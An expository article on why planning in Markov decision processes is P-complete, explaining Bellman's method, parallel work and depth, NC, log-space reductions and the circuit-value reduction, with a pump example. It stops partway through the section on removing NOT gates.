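# P-completeness of Markov decision process planning and the limits of parallel speedup

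## Markov decision processes and parallel computers

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. It consists of states, decisions, a cost for each decision in each state, and known probabilities for the next state given the current state and decision. Solving an MDP means finding the decisions that minimize expected cost. Operations researchers developed the model. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) describes it as the theoretical foundation of decision-theoretic planning and of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards and penalties.

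Ordinary computers can solve MDPs in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is P-complete, which places it among the problems least likely to be solved drastically faster by a computer with a huge number of processors. Understanding their theorem requires some knowledge of both optimal planning and the theory of parallel computation.

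### A pump that wears out

Take a factory pump that is good, worn or broken each morning. The owner either carries on or has the pump serviced. The whole MDP fits in a small table:

| State today | Decision | Cost today | State tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | carry on | 0 | good ½, worn ½ |
| good | service | 4 | good |
| worn | carry on | 1 | worn ½, broken ½ |
| worn | service | 4 | good |
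| broken | carry on | 6 | broken |
| broken | service | 10 | good |

(Carrying on with a broken pump means leaving it idle and losing 6 in output.)

An MDP has $n$ states and $m$ decisions. Decision $k$ in state $i$ has cost $c_i^k$ and leads to state $j$ with probability $p_{ij}^k$. The probabilities fill a table with $n \times n \times m$ entries, so an MDP with 1,000 states and 10 decisions has ten million of them. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's result about parallel speedup concerns MDPs given explicitly, with the full table as input.

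The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state holds everything about the past that matters for predicting the future. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that whether this holds depends more on the model than on the system being modelled. If old pumps fail more often than new ones, the owner can add the pump's age to the state, though this increases the number of states. Their running example is an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. When it tries to move to the next room, it might succeed 90% of the time and otherwise stay where it is.

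The pump's owner also sees the pump's current state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied planning when the state is only partly observed too, and found it much harder.

A policy is a rule that gives a decision for each state, or for each state and time step if time matters. "Service the pump unless it is good" is a policy. The policy and the starting state together determine the probability of every possible history, and the expected cost is the average cost of these histories, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the owner starts with a good pump and never services it. The first day costs 0. The second day costs 1 if the pump is worn, which has probability ½, so the expected cost over two days is 0.5.

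### Three ways of counting cost

That calculation stopped after two days. With a finite horizon, the planner adds up costs over a fixed number of steps $T$ and ignores any later costs.

Many problems have no natural last day. One remedy is to discount: the planner multiplies a cost that falls $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a repair bill of 10 tomorrow counts as 9 today, and the infinite sum of costs comes out finite. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 10, is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead still matter. Under the policy of servicing the pump unless it is good, the discounted costs from a good and a worn pump satisfy

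$$V(\text{good}) = 0.9\left[\tfrac12 V(\text{good}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{worn})\right], \qquad V(\text{worn}) = 4 + 0.9\,V(\text{good}),$$

and solving the two equations gives about 12.4 and 15.2.

The remaining criterion is the average cost per step over the long run. Under the same policy, the pump is good on two-thirds of mornings and worn on the rest, so the owner pays 4 every third day on average, or 4/3 per day. Running the pump until it breaks before repairing it costs 2.4 per day. Littman and colleagues note that this criterion is attractive because the planner does not have to choose a seemingly arbitrary discount rate, but that it is often awkward to analyse.

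Whatever the criterion, the value of a state is the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from it.

### The Bellman equation

Trying every policy is practical only for very small problems. Over three days, the pump's owner must make nine choices in advance, one for each state on each day. With two possible decisions for each choice, there are $2^9 = 512$ policies. For $n$ states, $m$ possible decisions in each state and $T$ steps, there are $m^{nT}$ policies.

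Richard Bellman's way round this, published in the 1950s, is to start from the end. Let $V_t(i)$ be the value of state $i$ with $t$ steps left, and set $V_0(i) = 0$ for every state. Then

$$V_t(i) = \min_k \Big[\, c_i^k + \sum_j p_{ij}^k \, V_{t-1}(j) \Big].$$

The best decision today minimizes the sum of today's cost and the expected value of tomorrow's state, and that minimum is the best total. The best way to act from tomorrow's state onward doesn't depend on what happened today, so $V_{t-1}$ contains everything about the future that today's choice requires.

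For the pump, one day before the end, there is no tomorrow to protect, and the cheapest decision today is to carry on in every state. The values are 0 for good, 1 for worn and 6 for broken. With two days left,

$$\begin{aligned}
V_2(\text{good}) &= \min\{\,0 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot 1,\;\; 4 + 0\,\} = 0.5\\
V_2(\text{worn}) &= \min\{\,1 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot 6,\;\; 4 + 0\,\} = 4\\
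V_2(\text{broken}) &= \min\{\,6 + 6,\;\; 10 + 0\,\} = 10
\end{aligned}$$

where the left entry in each pair of braces is for carrying on and the right one for service. Feeding these three numbers back into the equation gives the values with three days left:

| Days left | good | worn | broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (carry on) | 1 (carry on) | 6 (carry on) |
| 2 | 0.5 (carry on) | 4 (service) | 10 (service) |
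| 3 | 2.25 (carry on) | 4.5 (service) | 10.5 (service) |

The table gives the optimal policy along with the values. It also shows why a finite-horizon policy must depend on the time left, because servicing a worn pump is optimal with two days left but not with one. This method, called dynamic programming, required computing 18 candidate sums instead of evaluating 512 policies.

In a discounted problem there is no last day to start from. The Bellman equation becomes

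$$V(i) = \min_k \Big[\, c_i^k + \gamma \sum_j p_{ij}^k \, V(j) \Big],$$

with the same unknown $V$ on both sides. As Littman and colleagues explain, there is always an optimal policy that ignores the date, and a planner can read it off by taking, in each state, the decision that attains the minimum. One way to find $V$ is value iteration, which repeats the backward step for longer and longer horizons until the numbers settle (how soon they do depends on the effective horizon). Another is linear programming, a general method for optimising under linear constraints, which gives the exact answer in polynomial time.

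Now suppose the owner hires assistants to fill in the table. Three of them can fill in a row together, one per state, since no entry in a row depends on the others. Six could split the work further, one per candidate sum. But however many assistants there are, they can't start on the third row before the second is finished. If there were a thousand states and a thousand days, a thousand assistants could work on each row together, but they would still have to fill in the thousand rows one after another, at least if they follow Bellman's method.

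### Work and depth

The parallel random-access machine is computer scientists' idealised version of this team of assistants. It has as many ordinary processors as one likes, running in lockstep. Each processor has an identifying number and its own memory, and all of them can read and write a common memory in a single step. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) takes as standard the version in which many processors may read the same memory cell at once but only one may write to it.

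No real computer has shared memory that fast. Blelloch and Maggs acknowledge this in *Parallel Algorithms*, but say the model is meant to help people design algorithms that can then be translated to real machines. In one translation they describe, processors reach memory through a network. If the network machine has as many processors as the ideal one, the program slows down by a factor of about the logarithm of that number. This slowdown is small compared with the differences considered here.

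Their introductory example is adding $n$ numbers. The obvious method keeps a running total and performs $n-1$ additions, each of which depends on the previous result. The parallel method adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. Sixteen numbers take 8 additions in the first round, then 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 15 additions in four rounds. A million numbers take 20 rounds.

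Both methods perform the same number of additions, but they differ in how many must happen in sequence. Work is the total number of elementary operations, and depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must follow one another. Both methods have work $n-1$, but the running total has depth $n-1$ and pairing has depth about $\log_2 n$.

Depth is the time a computation takes with unlimited processors. For a limited number $p$, Blelloch and Dhulipala (2018), in *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms*, give bounds on the running time in terms of work $W$ and depth $D$:

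$$\max\left(\frac{W}{p},\, D\right) \;\le\; \text{time} \;\le\; \frac{W}{p} + D.$$

A thousand processors can therefore add a million numbers in 1,000 to 1,020 steps, and at this scale the speedup is almost proportional to the number of processors. A million processors need 20 or 21 steps, and using a billion instead saves at most one step.

Logic circuits are an equivalent model, made of "and", "or" and "not" gates joined by wires that never form a loop, with no memory or program. Each gate has at most two inputs. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which corresponds to work, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Greenlaw and colleagues sketch why the two models are equivalent. A parallel machine can run a circuit by assigning one processor to each gate and letting the values spread for as many rounds as the circuit is deep. A parallel program can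 be turned into a circuit with one layer for each time step, where each layer contains a copy of every processor's logic and adds only logarithmic depth.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a general method needs a family of circuits, one for each input length. The theory requires a simple program that can generate the circuit for any given length. Without this requirement, the circuits could have answers built in that no program can compute, such as which programs eventually halt.

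### P, NC and log-space reductions

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length $N$ of the input. They mostly work with yes-or-no problems. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most about $N^k$ steps for some fixed $k$.

The class NC contains the problems that a parallel machine can solve in polylogarithmic time, at most about $(\log N)^c$ steps for a fixed $c$, with a polynomial number of processors. Stephen Cook named it "Nick's Class" after Nick Pippenger, who had studied circuits of polylogarithmic depth and polynomial size. Every problem in NC is also in P, because a single processor can do the work of polynomially many processors in turn and still finish in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC.

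Sorting shows how NC allows extra work in exchange for speed. To sort $n$ items, Greenlaw and colleagues assign a processor to every pair of items, $n^2$ in all, and make every comparison at once. They then use the pairing method to count how many items come before each one, which gives its place in the sorted list. This makes more comparisons than a good sequential method but takes only about $\log n$ time, which is exponentially faster.

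Reaching polylogarithmic time generally requires a polynomial number of processors. Parallel time can never be less than the best sequential time divided by the number of processors, so if a problem takes $N^3$ steps on one processor, solving it in $(\log N)^2$ steps takes nearly $N^3$ processors. Exponentially many processors are out of reach for all but the smallest inputs. Greenlaw and colleagues compare the assumption of polynomially many processors to the way theorists treat memory. Any real computer has a fixed amount of memory, but an engineer who knows how the need for it grows can work out how large a problem a given machine can handle. The common models of parallel computation can simulate one another with only polynomial losses in time and hardware, so a problem that is in NC on one of them is in NC on the others.

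The standard is still crude at ordinary input sizes. For an input of length one million, $(\log_2 N)^3$ is about 7,900, while $\sqrt{N}$ is only 1,000. An algorithm that runs in $\sqrt{N}$ steps does not meet the NC standard, but it would take fewer steps than a $(\log_2 N)^3$ algorithm on every realistic input up to several hundred million symbols. NC describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so proving that a problem lies outside NC would not show that a thousand processors are useless on it.

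Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems by translating one into the other. A reduction from problem $A$ to problem $A'$ is a procedure that turns every input for $A$ into an input for $A'$ with the same yes-or-no answer. Any method for solving $A'$ can then be used to solve $A$. The translation must be easy to compute. If it could use polynomial time, then for any $A$ in P it could solve the problem and output a trivial input for $A'$ with the same answer, so the reduction would not show how the difficulty of the two problems compares.

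A log-space reduction rules this out by limiting the translator's working memory to a constant multiple of $\log N$ bits. This limit excludes the input, which the translator can only read, and the output, which it can only write. Storing a position in an input of a million symbols takes 20 bits, so the translator can track only a few positions and counters. The small memory also makes the translation easy to parallelise. A program with $c\log_2 N$ bits of memory has only $N^c$ possible memory contents, so the number of configurations, meaning the memory contents together with the program's place in the input, is polynomial. A parallel machine can assign a processor to each configuration to work out the next one. It then computes where each configuration leads after two steps, then four, then eight, and covers the entire run after a logarithmic number of doublings. Every log-space reduction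 is therefore fast in parallel, so if $A$ reduces to a problem in NC, then $A$ is also in NC.

### Planning as a yes-or-no question

P and NC are classes of yes-or-no problems, but the goal of planning is to find a policy. The usual way to turn planning into a yes-or-no problem is to add a number $B$ to the input and ask whether the optimal expected cost from a given state is at most $B$. For the pump with three days left and a good start, the optimal expected cost is 2.25, so the answer is no for $B = 2$ and yes for $B = 2.5$. Each of the three criteria has its own version of this question.

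The yes-or-no question is enough to show that planning is hard. Anyone who could compute the optimal cost quickly in parallel could compare it with $B$ and answer the question just as quickly, so if the question has no fast parallel method, neither does computing the cost. However, a fast parallel method for the question may not give a fast one for the cost. Greenlaw and colleagues discuss the same issue for the problem of finding the largest flow through a network. A method for the yes-or-no question can be used to find the exact number by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, but each new question depends on the earlier answers, and each round yields only one more binary digit. Optimal costs in an MDP can have many digits, because each further step multiplies in another set of probabilities.

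All three versions of the planning question are in P. Linear programming solves the discounted and average-cost versions in polynomial time, and dynamic programming does the same for the finite-horizon version, provided that $T$ is not exponentially larger than the rest of the input. A horizon of $10^{30}$ days takes only 31 digits to write down but requires computing $10^{30}$ rows. Dynamic programming does not show that the finite-horizon question is in NC. With the pairing method for the sums and minimums, each row takes a depth of about $\log n + \log m$, but there are $T$ rows, and $T$ may be as large as the number of states.

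That alone is weak evidence. Each step of the running total also seemed to have to wait for the one before, until we regrouped the additions. Bellman's steps can be regrouped too, by working out how today's values depend directly on the values two days ahead, then four, then eight, as in the doubling argument for small-memory programs. But the formulas grow too quickly. For the pump, today's value of a single state is a minimum over 2 expressions in tomorrow's values, over as many as 16 in the values two days ahead, and over as many as 128 in the values three days ahead. Each further day multiplies the limit by eight. In a general MDP the factor is $m^n$ per step, which is too much for any polynomial number of processors.

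## What P-completeness says and why it counts as evidence

One way of regrouping Bellman's steps fails, but another might work. To rule out every way, someone would have to prove that planning lies outside NC, and nobody has proved this of any problem in P. Complexity theorists can instead prove that a problem is P-complete, which means that if it is in NC, so is every other problem in P.

A P-complete problem has to meet two conditions: it must belong to P itself, and there must be a log-space reduction to it from every other problem in P. P contains infinitely many problems with nothing obvious in common, but each can be solved by a program in polynomial time. The proof that the standard P-complete problem meets the second condition uses only this fact.

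### The circuit value problem

The input to the circuit value problem is a logic circuit together with a true or false value for each of its inputs. The question is whether the output is true. Take a circuit with inputs $x$ = true, $y$ = false and $z$ = true:

| Gate | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | $x$ and $y$ | false |
| $g_2$ | not $g_1$ | true |
| $g_3$ (output) | $g_2$ and $z$ | true |

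Each gate uses only inputs and earlier gates, so a computer can find the answer by evaluating each gate once, in order. The problem is therefore in P. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that it is also P-complete, by showing how to write any polynomial-time computation as a circuit.

The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can still run any ordinary program with only a polynomial slowdown. It has a long tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits on one cell. At each step the machine reads the symbol under the head, writes a new one, changes its internal state and moves the head at most one cell left or right.

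The whole run can be written as a table, with one row for each step and one column for each cell. An entry records the symbol in that cell and, if the head is there, the head's internal state. Because the head moves at most one cell at a time, each entry depends on only three entries in the row above: the one for the same cell and those for its two neighbours. A machine with 3 symbols and 4 internal states has 3 × 5 = 15 possible entries, counting "no head" as a fifth option, so an entry fits into 4 bits. The same fixed block of gates can therefore compute every entry below the first row from 12 bits in the row above.

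A machine that runs for $T$ steps can reach at most $T$ cells on either side of its starting point, so about $2T^2$ copies of the block cover the entire run. A few more gates check whether the last row contains the internal state that means "yes". If $T$ is polynomial in the input length, so is the size of the circuit. The translation needs very little memory because the translator prints the same block repeatedly and only has to track its current row and column, which takes about 40 bits for a run of a million steps.

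The circuit has at least one layer for every step of the program. A method that could evaluate any circuit of $M$ gates in $(\log_2 M)^2$ rounds would shorten the run of every program. With 50 gates in a block, a run of a million steps becomes a circuit of about $10^{14}$ gates, which the method would evaluate in about 2,200 rounds.

### If one P-complete problem is in NC

The same argument works for any P-complete problem. Suppose $A$ is P-complete and someone finds an NC algorithm for it. Let $B$ be any other problem in P, with an input of length $N$.

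The log-space reduction from $B$ to $A$ is fast in parallel, and its output has length at most $N^c$ for some constant $c$. An algorithm for $A$ that takes $(\log M)^k$ steps on inputs of length $M$ therefore handles the translated input in at most

$$(\log N^c)^k = c^k (\log N)^k$$

steps, which is still polylogarithmic in $N$. The number of processors is a polynomial of a polynomial, and so still a polynomial. Hence $B$ is in NC. Since $B$ could be any problem in P, and NC lies inside P, the two classes are equal.

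If NC ≠ P, then no P-complete problem is in NC. Calling P-complete problems "inherently sequential" therefore assumes that NC ≠ P.

Once one problem is known to be P-complete, it is easier to prove that others are. To show that a problem in P is P-complete, it is enough to give a log-space reduction from the circuit value problem to it, because two log-space reductions can be combined into one. The intermediate text may be too long to store, but the second reduction can rerun the first to recompute each symbol as needed. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved their theorem about planning this way.

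### Evidence that NC and P differ

Most of the evidence is that people have looked for fast parallel algorithms for P-complete problems and have not found any. These problems include linear programming, finding the largest flow through a network, and predicting whether a given cell in Conway's Game of Life will be alive after a given number of steps. Researchers in different fields worked on them for their own reasons, and a fast parallel algorithm for any one of them would have led to fast parallel algorithms for all. Airlines and refineries routinely solve large linear programs, so people have had good reason to look. But the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the number of problems suggests, because a proof of P-completeness also discourages people from looking.

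NC = P is also a very strong claim about computation in general. It would mean that a parallel machine with polynomially many processors could run any polynomial-time program in polylogarithmic time, even one written so that each step depends on the last. Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa showed in 1985 that a parallel machine can carry out any $T$-step Turing machine computation in about $\sqrt{T}$ steps, but their method needs exponentially many processors, and $\sqrt{T}$ is still far from polylogarithmic.

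There is also a proof for a restricted kind of parallel machine, one that can add, multiply and compare whole numbers but cannot look at their binary digits. In 1999, Ketan Mulmuley proved that no such machine can solve the maximum-flow problem in polylogarithmic time with polynomially many processors, even when the allowed time grows with the number of digits in the input. He varied the capacities of the network's links along a straight line and counted the points where the formula for the largest flow changes. There can be exponentially many such points, and a fast machine of this kind cannot distinguish enough cases to handle them all.

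The restricted model still covers most parallel algorithms for optimisation and algebra, as well as Bellman's method, because they use only arithmetic and comparisons. But the theorem depends on the machine receiving each large number as a single unit whose digits it cannot read. If each binary digit arrived as a separate 0 or 1, the machine could simulate logic gates with arithmetic ("and" is multiplication, "not" is $1-x$), and the same lower bound would prove NC ≠ P. The result also does not carry over automatically from maximum flow to planning, because reductions between P-complete problems can read and rewrite digits, which Mulmuley's machines cannot do.

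A 1983 theorem by Leslie Valiant, Sven Skyum, Stuart Berkowitz and Charles Rackoff is a reason for caution. It concerns algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply instead of computing "and" and "or", so each circuit computes a polynomial in its inputs. They proved that if the circuit has polynomial size and the polynomial has polynomial degree, then there is an equivalent circuit, still of polynomial size, with depth of only about $(\log n)^2$, however deep the original was. Lance Fortnow gives this form of the result in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. So for low-degree algebraic computations, the counterparts of P and NC are equal.

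For example, the determinant (a number computed from a square table of numbers) is in NC, although the usual way to compute it, Gaussian elimination, looks as sequential as Bellman's method. Gaussian elimination clears the table one column at a time, and each stage needs the results of the one before. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* (Limaye and Husfeldt, 2026) calls the determinant's membership in NC far from obvious.

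The theorem does not cover all of P because of its condition on degree. Squaring a number $n$ times in a row takes $n$ multiplications and turns $x$ into $x^{2^n}$. Each gate can at most double the degree, so every algebraic circuit for this polynomial has depth at least $n$. When arithmetic gates replace logic gates, the degree can double with every layer, so a logic circuit with 1,000 layers may become a polynomial of degree $2^{1000}$. The high powers are redundant for values of 0 and 1, since $x^2 = x$, but nobody has found how to use this to make every logic circuit shallow.

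### Bipartite matching

A problem with no known NC algorithm is not necessarily P-complete. Until June 2026, bipartite matching had no known NC algorithm, and nobody had shown it to be P-complete either. In this problem there are $n$ workers and $n$ jobs, and a table with a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere. The question is whether every worker can be given a different job that they can do.

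The textbook method for bipartite matching builds an assignment one pair at a time, rearranging earlier pairs where necessary, and each rearrangement depends on the current assignment. Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Bipartite Matching is in NC*, write that this approach "appears inherently sequential" and that its best parallel version takes about $n^{2/3}$ time. For $n$ = 1,000,000 workers, $n^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $(\log_2 n)^2$ is about 400.

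In 1979 László Lovász found a different method. The determinant of the table is a sum with one term for each way of giving every worker a different job, and a term is nonzero only if all the workers can do the jobs it gives them. If no complete assignment exists, the determinant is zero. But it can also be zero when assignments exist, because terms can cancel. When two workers can both do both jobs, the determinant is $1 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 1 = 0$, although there are two complete assignments. Lovász therefore replaced the 1s with random numbers. With 4 and 7 in the first row and 2 and 6 in the second, the determinant is $24 - 14 = 10$, which shows that a complete assignment exists. If the random numbers come from a range of size $100n$, the method misses an existing assignment at most 1% of the time.

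Because the determinant is in NC, this gave a fast parallel method, but it needs random numbers and can make mistakes. In the 1980s, two groups of researchers extended the randomised approach to find an assignment as well as detect one (Aaronson, 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). About a decade ago, Stephen Fenner, Rohit Gurjar and Thomas Thierauf removed the randomness, but their method needs a number of processors that grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and a base-2 logarithm, that is about $10^{30}$.

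Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Roshan Raj and Thierauf finally removed both the randomness and the excess processors. They add extra columns to the table and replace each 1 with a fixed block of numbers, built from powers so that an assignment cannot be missed because of cancellation. Limaye and Husfeldt work out that each block has 75 rows and 28 columns when there are three workers. A complete assignment exists exactly when the rows of the enlarged table are linearly independent, that is, when no row is a combination of the others, and an NC algorithm can test this. Chatterjee and colleagues also show how to find an assignment in NC.

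The 2026 result did not prove that NC equals P, because bipartite matching is not known to be P-complete. If it were, Lovász's method would have given every problem in P a fast randomised parallel algorithm in 1979. Specialists had expected the 2026 result. Chatterjee and colleagues note that widely believed conjectures imply that efficient randomised algorithms have efficient deterministic counterparts. In a comment on Limaye and Husfeldt's post, the complexity theorist Eric Allender describes matching as one of surprisingly few natural problems that are not complete for any of the standard complexity classes.

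The history of matching shows that a good deterministic parallel algorithm can take more than four decades to find, which should lower confidence in arguments from failed searches. But for nearly all of that time matching had a fast randomised parallel algorithm, and no P-complete problem is known to have one.

Whether a problem is in NC or P-complete can also depend on the size of its numbers. Maximum flow with small capacities reduces to bipartite matching, so it is now known to be in NC too, but maximum flow is P-complete when the capacities have many digits.

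### P versus NC in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no one had announced a solution to P versus NC. The date matters because AI systems had been settling questions in complexity theory that autumn. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). One of them shows that random numbers do not help programs with logarithmic memory. The problems such programs solve were already known to be in NC, so this result does not settle whether NC equals P.

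On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. VP is the class of low-degree polynomials with small algebraic circuits, which Valiant and his colleagues showed can be made shallow. The new theorem shows that some polynomials lie outside this class, so it does not address whether deep logic circuits can do more than shallow ones. Fortnow adds that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than logic circuits, so the proof does not separate the corresponding classes for logic circuits either.

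OpenAI's November 24 paper on matrix multiplication includes the result that deciding whether all $n$ items in a list are different requires a logic circuit whose size grows like $n$ times a power of $\log n$. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind were only linear. The new bound is still far too weak to separate P from NC, which would require a problem in P that polylogarithmic-depth circuits of any polynomial size, even $n^{100}$, cannot solve.

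The exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying logical constraints, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Expert opinion favored the hypothesis, and many researchers relied on it. In October, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows only slightly more slowly than $n$, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. The support for NC ≠ P is of the same general kind, so it deserves slightly less trust than before. The reduction is small because the hypothesis failed by a narrow margin, whereas NC = P would require a drastic saving on every problem in P.

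Whether P equals NC is a different question from whether P equals NP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. Every problem in NC is in P, and every problem in P is in NP, but any combination of answers to the two questions is still possible.

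Opinions differ on how near a proof of P ≠ NP is. Fortnow wrote on December 3 that he does not expect to see one in his lifetime. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson says that a proof could come at any time and puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%, up from 95% after the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted. Planning with an explicit MDP is in P whether or not P = NP, and a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether such planning is in NC.

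### Averages, moderate speedups and approximations

P-completeness concerns the hardest inputs. Ladner's translation produces circuits with a very particular structure, and the circuits in some application may be much easier to evaluate. For example, if the output gate is an "or" and one of its inputs is plainly true, the rest of the circuit doesn't matter. An algorithm could be fast on 99% of the inputs that arise in practice without implying anything about whether NC equals P.

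Parallel hardware can also greatly speed up work on a P-complete problem, since many processors can evaluate each layer of a wide circuit together. Even a method that evaluated every circuit of $M$ gates in $\sqrt{M}$ rounds would not cast doubt on the belief that NC ≠ P. A program that runs for $T$ steps becomes a circuit with more than $T^2$ gates, so the method would take more than $T$ rounds on it and be no faster than running the program. Conversely, an NC algorithm need not be useful. Allender said no when a reader asked whether the matching result would mean faster parallel programs in practice.

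Finally, the yes-or-no version of an optimisation problem requires an exact comparison with a bound. Depending on the problem, an approximate answer may be much easier to get in parallel. For maximum flow, Maria Serna and Paul Spirakis found a fast randomised parallel method in 1991 that comes as close to the optimum as the user likes. In the same year, however, Serna proved that even approximating the optimum of a linear program is P-complete.

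## The proof that planning is P-complete

The usual proof that infinite-horizon MDPs are solvable in polynomial time works by writing them as linear programs. *Linear programming is log-space hard for P* (Dobkin, Lipton and Reiss, 1979) gave a log-space reduction from every problem in P to linear programming. In the same year Leonid Khachiyan published a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, which made it P-complete. This left open whether planning is P-complete, because writing a problem as a linear program shows only that it is no harder than linear programming. It may be much easier. For example, finding the shortest route through a network can also be written as a linear program, but it is in NC.

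Papadimitriou, then at Stanford, and Tsitsiklis, at MIT, asked whether highly parallel algorithms could solve MDPs. They first gave their answer in an MIT report in 1985, and *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* appeared in the journal *Mathematics of Operations Research* in August 1987. Theorem 1 of *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* is that planning is P-complete under all three criteria: finite horizon, discounted cost and average cost. (In a later note, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *Erratum*, corrected a single expression, in the part about partly observed states. Theorem 1 stands as printed.)

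The proof is a log-space reduction from the circuit value problem. It turns any logic circuit into an MDP whose optimal cost is zero if the circuit's output is true and positive if it is false.

### A state for every gate

We assume for now that the circuit has AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. The MDP has one state for each gate, counting the inputs as gates, plus an end state. The planner starts at the output gate and moves backwards along the wires, one gate per step, until it reaches an input. If that input is false, the planner receives a reward of −1. All other rewards are 0.

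| State | Planner's decision | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | first or second input | 0 | the chosen input |
| AND gate | none | 0 | each input with probability ½ |
| true input | none | 0 | end |
| false input | none | 1 | end |
| end | none | 0 | end |

The horizon $T$ is the number of gates, and the bound $B$ is 0, so the question is whether the planner can avoid incurring any cost. A circuit has no loops, so the planner never visits a gate twice and always reaches an input and incurs its cost within $T$ steps.

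One example is the circuit $(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ OR } x_3)$, with $x_1$ true and the other two inputs false. Call the OR gates $g_1$ and $g_2$ and the AND gate $g_3$. The planner starts at $g_3$ and moves to $g_1$ or $g_2$ with equal probability. From $g_1$ it can move to $x_1$, which is true, at no cost. From $g_2$ both moves lead to a false input, which costs 1. The optimal expected cost is therefore ½, and the circuit evaluates to false. If $x_3$ is also true, the planner can move from $g_2$ to $x_3$ at no cost, so the optimal expected cost is 0 and the circuit evaluates to true.

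Bellman's method gives the following values for the original inputs:

| Steps left | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Longer horizons, including $T = 6$, repeat the last row. If 0 stands for true and any positive number for false, the first row gives the correct truth values for the inputs, the second for the inputs and the OR gates, and the third for the whole circuit. These values are correct because the Bellman equation for an OR gate takes the minimum of two values, which is 0 if at least one of them is 0. For an AND gate, it takes their average, which is 0 only if both are 0. On this MDP, Bellman's method evaluates the circuit layer by layer, and each row depends on the one before because each gate depends on its inputs.

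### Both directions of the proof

Suppose the circuit is true. Let the planner move from each true OR gate to a true input, which must exist, and choose arbitrarily at the other OR gates. The planner starts at a true gate. Both inputs of a true AND gate are true, so either result of the coin flip leads to a true input. The planner therefore visits only true gates and ends at a true input with a total cost of 0, whatever the coin flips. Since no cost is negative, 0 is optimal.

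Now suppose the circuit is false. Both inputs of a false OR gate are false, so the planner has no good move there. A false AND gate has at least one false input, and the coin leads to it with probability at least ½. Whatever the policy, then, the planner moves from a false gate to another false gate with probability at least ½. If the circuit has depth $d$, the planner reaches an input after at most $d$ moves, and that input is false with probability at least $2^{-d}$. Every policy therefore has an expected cost of at least

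$$2^{-d} > 0.$$

The second half of the proof covers policies that depend on the time step or the planner's past moves, or that make random decisions, because no decision at a false OR gate leads to a true input.

Writing down the free policy for a true circuit requires knowing which gates are true, and finding that out is the original problem. Adding one state before the output gate makes even the first decision hard. In this state, the planner can either enter the circuit for free or stop for a fee of $2^{-T}$, where $T$ is the number of gates. If the circuit is true, entering is better because it costs nothing. If it is false, entering costs at least $2^{-d}$, which is more than the fee because the depth $d$ is always less than $T$. So a fast parallel method for finding only the best first move, without its cost or the rest of the policy, would also evaluate every circuit.

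### Removing the NOT gates

An MDP state cannot represent a NOT gate, because its value would have to be low when the value of the next state is high. The Bellman equation only adds costs and takes averages and minimums, so raising the value of a next state can never lower the value of the current one.

The NOT gates therefore have to be removed before the translation to an MDP begins. Greenlaw and colleagues describe a method by Leslie Goldschlager that gives every gate a twin with the opposite value. The twin of "$a$ AND $b$" is an OR gate whose inputs are the twins of $a$ and $b$, because $a$ and $b$ are not both true exactly when at least one of them is false. Similarly, the twin of an OR gate is an AND gate. A NOT gate with input $a$ becomes a copy of $a$'s twin, and its own twin becomes a copy of $a$. Only the circuit's inputs still need to be negated, and the translating program can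 do this as it writes them down. The new circuit has about twice as many gates.

For example, the circuit from the previous section computed $(\text{NOT } (x \text{ AND } y)) \text{ AND } z$ with $x$ and $z$ true and $y$ false. Without NOT gates, it becomes

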